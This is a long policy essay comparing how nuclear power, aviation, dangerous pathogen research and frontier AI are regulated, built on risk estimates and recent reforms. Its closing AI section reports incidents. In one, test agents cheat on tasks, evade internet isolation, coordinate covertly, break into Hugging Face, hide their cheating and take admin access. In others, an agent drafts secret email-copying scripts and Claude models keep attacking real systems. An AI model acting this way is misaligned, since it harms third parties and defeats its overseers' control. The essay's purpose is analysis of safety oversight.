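Japan closed its reactors after Fukushima and burned imported fuel instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) finds that electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which have 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600, roughly twice the number of deaths that Fukushima Prefecture attributes to the disaster's aftermath.

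The government was also urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not explain all of the deaths. The larger difficulty is that the deaths support more than one conclusion. They are a good reason not to close every reactor after one accident, but they are also part of the harm the accident caused. TEPCO might have prevented the accident by acting on its own calculation of the tsunami risk, so a regulator could also cite the 4,600 deaths as a reason to have been stricter in 2008.

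### A nuclear regulator modelled on the FAA

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has designed oil tankers and a molten-salt reactor, asks why the NRC can't be more like the FAA. He points out that the FAA requires every airliner to carry recorders built to survive a crash that kills everyone on board, so it plainly expects crashes. He accuses the NRC of claiming that a release of radioactive material is both intolerable and almost impossible. He thinks the NRC should admit that there will be more releases, and that almost all of them will do no detectable harm outside the plant.

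He calls this "lying", which is unfair to an agency that publishes accident frequencies and requires emergency plans. But he has a point about the past. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1970s, licensing reviews no longer considered meltdowns because regulators assumed that other measures would prevent them. Research on how a molten core behaves had stopped for the same reason.

Devanney would also replace detailed design rules with full-scale tests that a prototype passes or fails. Aircraft makers load a wing to at least one and a half times the largest load expected in service, and blow a blade off an engine at full power to check that the casing contains the debris. A reactor maker might have to cut off a prototype's coolant, or disable its emergency shutdown and cut off all its power.

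Engineers did something close to this in April 1986, when they stopped the cooling pumps of EBR-II, a small experimental reactor at a laboratory in Idaho, while it was running at full power with its automatic shutdown disabled. As the reactor heated up, its power fell by itself, and the test did no damage.

That is good evidence about physics, because a reactor that has shed its heat without pumps will probably do so again. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. Even 30 successful tests would show only, by the rule of three, that the reactor fails fewer than one such test in ten. Morone and Woodhouse add that each test follows only one of the many courses a meltdown can take, so even several deliberate meltdowns would probably be inconclusive. Testing a prototype can't reveal a bad weld in the fortieth copy, or a crew that leaves two valves closed after maintenance. Airliners have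 the same problem, but thousands of them soon build up a service record.

Devanney's praise for fixed rules is harder to accept. The FAA regularly changes the requirements for existing aircraft through airworthiness directives, and it made airlines refit older jets after the TWA 800 explosion. Yet Devanney says the FAA doesn't change its rules retroactively, and he would exempt reactor designs that have passed their tests from any later change. Under that exemption, the NRC would lack the power that has probably done most to make flying safe.

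Under his plan, a certified design could go on any site where the local government agreed and the strongest earthquake on record was weaker than the shaking the prototype survived. Historical records are too short for this earthquake rule to be safe, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed.

He would fund the regulator with a charge on nuclear electricity, so that it no longer earned fees from slow reviews. But a regulator that closed a plant, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, would then cut its own income. He also wants Congress to stop the regulator from requiring nuclear power to be safer than other sources of electricity, and to have officials who break this rule fired and fined. The limit would depend heavily on which source was used for comparison. By the figures in the table above, a large reactor could kill about 200 people a year and still be as safe as coal, but to be as safe as wind it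 could cause almost no deaths.

Devanney doesn't admire the FAA either. He doubts that it has made flying much safer, and suspects that the expense of certifying a new aircraft led Boeing to put new engines on the old 737 rather than design a new plane. If he is right about Boeing, a costly precaution made an accident more likely. The same could happen with reactors if expensive approvals keep old designs in use.

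### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have already moved the NRC part of the way towards what its critics want. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the agency to license reactors efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and reduced fees for developers of new designs. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went further and gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations. When that deadline passed on 23 November 2026, some of the largest changes were apparently still unfinished.

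| Change | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, an optional licensing route for new kinds of reactor | In force |
| Use of evidence from government test reactors | Final rule issued on 22 October |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the reactor safety committee | Due on 1 February 2027 unless there are significant objections |
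| New radiation rules | Proposed in July, could take effect early in 2027 |
| Broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed |

Part 53 came from a 2019 law rather than the executive order. It is more performance-based than the older rules, which suits reactors that aren't cooled by water.

The October rule comes closest to Devanney's prototypes. A company that has tested a reactor in an Energy Department or military programme can now use the results when it applies for a commercial licence. It must identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Opponents worried that some of the data would be secret and that the military accepts different risks, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants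 to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

Contested hearings, in which members of the public can challenge a licence, often used to take years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives the new limits as 18, 12 or six months, depending on how complicated the case is. Hearings will start soon after the NRC accepts an objection for argument, rather than after its staff finish their technical review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers. The new timetable should save developers a lot of money, but objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full analysis.

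The change to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, looks like a poor trade. The committee would lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports an estimated saving of less than $400,000 a year. The committee helped expose the weakness of containment buildings in 1966, and one such warning could save enough money to fund the committee for centuries.

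### The dispute over small doses

Current rules limit a nuclear worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. Companies must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits, a principle known as ALARA. It rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. A common estimate is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer for each 100 rem, so a worker who received the full limit every year for 30 years would have an added risk of:

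5 × 30 ÷ 100 × 0.05 = 7.5 per cent

Few workers receive anything like that much, and ALARA is one reason.

The model is hard to check at low doses, because ordinary cancers hide any small increase. Devanney wants to abandon it. He says that 1,000 rem within hours is fatal, while the same dose spread over 50 years would almost certainly do no detectable harm, and that the model treats the two as equal. But the model estimates cancers, not the radiation sickness caused by a large sudden dose. His slow dose is also four times the present limit for workers. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, and found that deaths from solid cancers rose with total dose even when it built up over years.

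Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the rule that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the agency proposed to keep the model and drop ALARA. It found too little scientific evidence for a threshold below which radiation is safe (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The main dose limits would stay, and companies would have to take stronger measures as workers' doses approached them. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026).

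The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit where drivers must also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep protecting people. The comparison also overlooks that a speeding driver endangers himself, while a company that saves money on shielding exposes its workers.

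Supporters of nuclear power are unhappy for the opposite reason. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) complains that the proposal would save the industry only $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 per reactor. It prefers the fixed limits recommended by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which would raise the public's dose limit fivefold and leave the workers' limit unchanged. Nieh expects most of the benefit to go to new reactors, whose designers would know how much shielding they need.

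If the saving is that small, ALARA can't be a major reason why existing plants are expensive. The NRC could also fix ALARA's vagueness more simply. It already puts a price on radiation exposure when it weighs the costs and benefits of its own rules, and it could require companies to make any reduction in exposure that costs less than that price. Designers would have a definite number, and companies would still have a reason to go below the dose limit.

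Nieh has said that the reforms respond to an urgent demand for electricity from AI, data centres and industry. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments are using a supposed race to build AI as an excuse to weaken nuclear safety. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Demand for electricity is a good reason to hire more reviewers and remove pointless steps, but it doesn't change how safe a reactor needs to be.

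The NRC is losing reviewers instead. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency's most experienced people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A shorter deadline can force an agency to drop unnecessary work, but with fewer experts, the agency will find it harder to tell which work is unnecessary.

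## Research on dangerous pathogens, where one accident could start a pandemic

A reactor can release only the radioactive material inside it, which thins out as it spreads, whereas a virus multiplies in everyone it infects. The influenza pandemic of 1918 began naturally and killed roughly 50 million people, so a similar virus could do far more harm than any reactor accident if it escaped. Once it was spreading through a city, the only defences would be quarantine, drugs and vaccines, and a vaccine against a new virus takes months to make. The worst possible accident is therefore a stronger reason to regulate research on such viruses strictly than to regulate nuclear power strictly, yet the United States regulates the research much less closely.

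### Biosafety levels and funding conditions

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 2 is for common causes of disease such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes that can infect people through the air and may kill them, so the rooms draw air inwards to contain leaks. At level 4, for the deadliest microbes, staff use sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

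In the United States, most of the rules are conditions of research funding. An institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow the agency's guidelines on genetically altered material and have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and consists mostly of the institution's own staff. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August to extend the rules to all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease. Institutions would also have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026).

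The Federal Select Agent Program is closer to nuclear licensing. Anyone who holds a pathogen on its list must register and accept inspections, whoever pays for the work. But the program covers only listed pathogens. Also, the two agencies that run it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, have their own laboratories that handle these pathogens.

No single independent agency licenses all of this research. NIH both funds and oversees it, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the commission had a similar double role. The research also has no numerical safety goal. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), reviewers ask whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood", which one committee could take to mean 1 in 100 and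 another 1 in 10,000.

Laboratories do not routinely carry out probabilistic risk assessments. The US government commissioned one large study, which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific finished in 2016. It mostly estimated how risky experiments were relative to one another, because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about 60 per cent of people with recorded infections, but it rarely spread between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the researchers wanted to find genetic markers that would help health agencies spot a dangerous strain in nature.

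Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014, after accidents at several federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

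During the second pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many people the research could be expected to kill. American laboratories had reported four infections at level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.002 a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent:

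0.002 × 0.05 = 1 pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years

0.002 × 0.6 = about 1 in 800 laboratory-years

They assumed that a pandemic would make 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people ill and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those. That comes to between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Their published result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (Multiplying all the lowest and all the highest inputs gives a slightly wider range, from 1,700 to 1.9 million.)

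Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that his laboratory should not be compared to an average American one. He calculated that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The high end of his estimate is about 40 million times lower than the high end of the estimate based on average American laboratories. The table breaks down this difference.

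| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 |
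| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) used the rule of three to argue that this record shows only that the infection rate is below about 1 in 680 per laboratory-year, compared with the 1 in 511 they had used. They added that workers had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that many infections go unreported.

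The factor of 10 for cabinets and training is Fouchier's own assumption. He considered it conservative, but admitted that nobody knows exactly how effective each safety measure is.

A more serious problem is that he multiplied the factors as though the defences were independent. Both the drugs and the quarantine depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Together they are supposed to divide the risk by 500. If staff miss one exposure in ten, the remaining risk is

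0.9 × 1/500 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

so the two measures divide the risk by only about 10. Fouchier thought the laboratory's monitoring made unnoticed exposures unlikely, which may be true, but his answer depends heavily on how unlikely they are.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure is also hard to believe, because it assumes a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and still kills 60 per cent of the people who fall ill. Fouchier pointed out that doctors rarely record mild cases of H5N1, so the true death rate is probably much lower. He added that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and he doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread as well in people. But Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues found that how well a type of flu spreads among ferrets explains about two-thirds of the variation in how well it spreads among people (*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to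 transmission in humans*, 2015). If ferrets do predict human spread well, the experiments are more useful, but an escape would also be more dangerous.

### What a regulator can do with such a range

Averaging the two estimates is pointless because one is 40 million times larger than the other, so their average is almost exactly half the larger one.

A regulator could instead give credit only for defences supported by evidence, as nuclear regulators often do. Suppose it accepts the smaller staff, the vaccine and the drugs, for which Fouchier had data. Together they divide the risk by about 49, so a pandemic would start once in every 42,000 to 500,000 laboratory-years. Even at the lower rate, and with 17 million deaths, one laboratory would cause 34 expected deaths a year. The British limit for industrial sites, extended with a slope of −1, would allow such an accident only once in 1.7 billion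 years.

The laboratory would then have to earn the rest of the credit, either by running drills to find out how many exposures its monitoring catches or by showing from experience that staff obey quarantine. Neither would establish a figure like one in 33 billion years, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed would raise the risk to 1 in 10 million a year, if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest rate applied in that case. But a regulator could learn from such evidence whether the laboratory is closer to the average or to Fouchier's description of it.

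### Escapes as precursors

Microbes have escaped from laboratories many times, usually with limited harm.

| Year | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Probably China or the Soviet Union | A flu strain almost identical to one from around 1950 spread worldwide |
| 1978 | Birmingham, England | Smallpox killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory |
| 1979 | Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | Anthrax from a military plant killed at least 66 people |
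| 2003–04 | Singapore, Taipei and Beijing | Workers caught SARS, and the Beijing outbreak reached nine people and killed one |
| 2007 | Pirbright, England | Foot-and-mouth virus, probably from leaking drains, infected cattle nearby |

The 1977 flu is the only one of these that caused a pandemic. A laboratory accident or a vaccine trial probably started it, but Fouchier is right that nobody knows what happened. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so that pandemic can't settle the argument about risk.

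The Beijing outbreak bears on Fouchier's calculation. Investigators found no single accident that explained it and suspected that staff had handled live virus that they thought was dead. Nobody knew the workers had been near live virus, so nobody quarantined them in time. Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing contacts, which shows that some defences can work after a release. Flu would be harder to stop because people can spread it before they feel ill.

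At Pirbright, people had known for years that the drains needed replacing. The ministry that licensed the site was also a major customer of its main laboratory. After the outbreak, a government review recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive.

Smaller incidents are common. ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen* quotes a 2014 estimate that incidents with regulated pathogens had been happening more than twice a week. Most did no harm, but in aviation, airlines and regulators learn from harmless incidents like these. American laboratories have no national confidential reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for pilots. Nobody can turn incident reports into rates either, because there is no good count of how many laboratories do each kind of work. A reporting scheme would cost little and would help both sides of the dispute replace assumptions with data.

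### US policy since May 2025

The Biden administration wrote a new oversight policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. The order also called for a new policy within 120 days.

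The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after it was due. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of such research. The government will not fund an experiment that seeks a listed outcome, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, interprets it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

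If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, the researcher's institution must assess its risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, which decides. This is the nearest the United States has come to one reviewer for the whole field, but the body covers only federally funded work and can only make recommendations, on which it must publish an annual report. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) had called for the government to publish each review before the work began.

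Researchers first judge their own proposals, much as the FAA's designees do. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours, and anyone who fails to do so can lose federal funding for up to five years. Unlike pilots, researchers get no protection under the policy when they report a mistake.

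The national review body was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

The largest gap is privately funded research. The executive order called for a strategy on it within 180 days, but the 2026 policy includes only a promise that a working group will explore the options. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Computer-only research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern, although a White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their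 orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also require a review of the scattered federal powers over biosecurity, but that falls far short of creating a licensing agency.

### Refusing permission

When the FAA or the NRC rejects an application, the company can usually improve its design and reapply. Under the 2026 policy, a prohibited experiment cannot receive federal money, however strong its containment. This is a third approach to regulation, because the policy denies funding without waiting for an accident or asking the applicant to prove that one is unlikely.

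Refusing to approve an experiment is attractive when nobody can agree on its risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the Nazi doctors' trial. They argue that an experiment that endangers lives is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them. Only the knowledge that safer research can't supply therefore counts as a benefit of the dangerous experiment. A regulator who thinks that benefit is small can refuse the experiment without deciding whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in 33 billion.

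Fouchier's main reply is that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. This comparison matters only if the research makes natural pandemics less deadly. If they kill a million people every 30 years, the average is about 33,000 deaths a year. One laboratory's experiments would have to prevent about 6 per cent of those deaths to outweigh Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 2,000 deaths. That would be a lot for one laboratory to achieve, but nobody has measured the benefit any better than the risk. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

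Refusal also can't replace the other two designs. Deciding whether to forbid an experiment requires analyzing in advance what it will produce. A ban can stay too strict for years because nobody gains experience with the forbidden work. NIH could loosen its 1976 gene-splicing rules because scientists had tested some of the worst cases under containment. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, but the reviewers may have little new evidence about the prohibited experiments.

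A government can refuse only research that it controls, and a ban in one country may move the work elsewhere. Refusal worked fairly well for smallpox because governments agreed to keep the remaining virus at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A ban is easiest to defend for mirror organisms, which the 2026 policy also covers. These are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one, so a ban doesn't take away anything people already use.

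## Whether advanced AI is more like aircraft or reactors

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so governments can hardly ban it altogether, as they could with mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026 a government minister, an aviation safety expert and a former OpenAI employee each suggested treating AI like an older technology, but they didn't all choose the same one.

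### Everyday harm, loss of control and misuse

People who disagree about the right comparison often have different accidents in mind. Most harm from AI so far has come from everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or an agent deleting a company's files. These mistakes happen often, each one hurts few people, and someone can usually find out what went wrong. Companies can learn from them much as builders learn from injuries and airlines learn from crashes.

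In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. In a mild case, an agent does something its operators forbade, and they switch it off an hour later. In the worst case that some researchers fear, a system far more capable than people copies itself to computers around the world, and nobody can ever switch it off.

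In mass-casualty misuse, the AI does what its user asks, such as designing a pathogen or shutting down a country's power grid. Aircraft inspectors look for parts that could break, but this kind of harm involves no malfunction.

### Nine features compared

The comparison below concerns loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, because everyday harms don't need a nuclear regulator.

| Feature | Airliners | Reactors | Frontier AI |
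|---|---|---|---|
| Worst accident | Hundreds of deaths | Thousands of deaths, mostly delayed, and lost land | Unknown (some researchers include human extinction) |
| Number of trials | About 40 million flights a year | About 440 reactors | Billions of uses, but few developers |
| Useful precursors | Many, with good reporting | Many, and analysts can estimate how close each came to a meltdown | Many, with poor reporting and no way to estimate how close they came |
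| Faults shared by every copy | Yes, within one model | Fewer, because plants differ | Yes, and the copies can act together |
| Control after release | Regulators can ground a model | Regulators can close a plant, but the fuel still needs cooling | Developers can withdraw a model only if they haven't published it |
| Time between designs | Years or decades | Decades | Months |
| Theory of how it fails | Mature | Mature for the physics, weaker for human error | None that experts agree on |
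| Harm during development | Mostly to test crews | Little until fuel is loaded | Has already reached other companies |
| Deliberate misuse | Hijacking | Sabotage or theft of material | Open to anyone with access |

No AI system has caused a disaster like Chernobyl, so claims about the worst possible AI accident rest on argument rather than records. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that within six to 12 months agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (reported in Lee 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Damage on that scale would exceed the $90 billion for compensation and clean-up after Fukushima, and would probably be more than any AI developer could pay. Amodei has a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful, although he was arguing for slower progress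 at the time.

Airliners of the same model share design faults, as the 737 MAX showed, but they crash one at a time. Copies of an AI model are identical, and thousands can run at once and exchange messages, so the same fault can appear in many of them simultaneously. This is another example of common-cause failure, and it makes a second copy a poor safeguard against the first copy's mistakes.

One advantage of identical copies is that if a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can replace every copy within hours, much faster than any airline can refit a fleet. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and no regulator can take every copy out of use.

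Downer thinks airliners became reliable partly because their designs changed slowly enough for old lessons to apply to new aircraft. If he is right, AI lacks one of the main conditions for learning from accidents, because frontier developers release new models several times a year. Reactor engineers rely instead on analysis. They can calculate how much heat the fuel will give off after shutdown and list what would have to fail before it melts. Nobody can produce such a list by examining a model's weights, so developers mostly find out what a model will do by running it. Even this may mislead them in a way that testing a pump would not, because models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, a concern reported in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

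Advanced AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it changes too fast for aviation's method and is too poorly understood for the nuclear one.

Aviation and nuclear regulators give their main approval before operation begins. This works because a prototype airliner endangers mainly its crew, and a reactor without fuel can't melt down. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, so an approval just before release may come too late.

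Neither comparison fits misuse well. Airports screen passengers and reactors have armed guards to limit who can get near the machine, but AI companies want as many customers as possible. Analysts also cannot easily include misuse in a probabilistic risk assessment, because attackers look for whichever defence the analysts neglected.

### What ten quiet years would prove

Suppose that ten developers each run frontier models for ten years without a catastrophe. Together they have 100 developer-years of experience, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, with 95 per cent confidence:

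3 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.03, or about 3 per cent a year for each developer

If the risk were that high, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the ten developers would cause a catastrophe in the following year. The ten developers would need to operate for 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that each one's risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, the NRC's limit for core damage.

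Even the 3 per cent figure assumes that the developers' systems stayed the same. If the models changed so much that only the latest year's record counted, the limit would be about 26 per cent. Developers also copy each other's methods, so their ten records are not independent evidence.

Measuring AI risk per use, as aviation measures risk per flight-hour, makes sense for mistakes that are about equally likely each time, such as bad medical advice. But the risk of a catastrophe probably depends more on whether a new model can do something dangerous that older ones couldn't, and even billions of harmless uses of last year's model are weak evidence about that. This is a reason to measure catastrophic risk per developer-year, though that may seem an unfairly large unit.

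None of this shows that the risk is high. We would expect ten quiet years if the risk were 1 in a million, but they would also happen more than a third of the time if it were 1 in 100.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Precursors matter more because we can learn so little from the absence of catastrophes. The best-documented one began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents in the tests got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

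OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating, but some had read that the scorer would also check how they found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

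METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some looked for ways to hide their cheating in the test records, but the investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

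OpenAI had several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two of them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity broke one of OpenAI's internal systems. The security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the rebuild didn't know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

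Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers.

As before Three Mile Island, someone had seen the danger, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. However, OpenAI had only about six weeks between the first signs and the attack, while the nuclear industry had 18 months before the accident.

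An AI model is also harder to correct than an aircraft, where strengthening one part seldom disrupts an unrelated system. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour. It can change the training, but a change may have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

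The NRC calculates how close reactor precursors came to a catastrophe, but nobody can do this for this incident because nobody has a model of the defences that remained. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. She wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

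Cotra knows the incident better than almost anyone, but her figure is a judgement, and someone equally well informed could defend a much lower one. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control permanently, and OpenAI did stop them. But they took over some of the developer's own computers before anyone noticed, which is hard to dismiss as an ordinary software fault.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

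OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its own security tests and began to search their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

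The first three resulted from a mundane misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. The test computers had internet access, but the models were told there was none. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, at least at first.

Each incident involved a different model, and the three behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs but continued the attack.
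- Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, wrongly concluded that everything was staged, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model, the newest, stopped.

Anthropic notes that this fits with newer models behaving better, but that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents are better evidence that a lesson about one model may not apply to the next, even when the two are only a few months apart.

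Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester who tried a model a thousand times would probably not see such a failure, but a company that runs it far more often will. AI resembles aviation in that heavy use exposes rare faults while they are still fairly harmless. But this helps only if somebody looks for the faults, and nobody had looked for three months.

The incidents also illustrate why nuclear engineers want several barriers. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards used in its public models to measure what the models could do without them. It thought this was safe because the test computers were isolated. When the isolation failed, little else was in place to stop the models, although Anthropic says the public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. General Electric had similarly trusted emergency cooling in the 1960s.

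OpenAI's disclosure led another company to find its own failures within three days, which is faster than is usual in aviation. But OpenAI published voluntarily, and another developer might not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the main developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. AI therefore has plenty of precursors, but nothing like NASA's system for collecting them.

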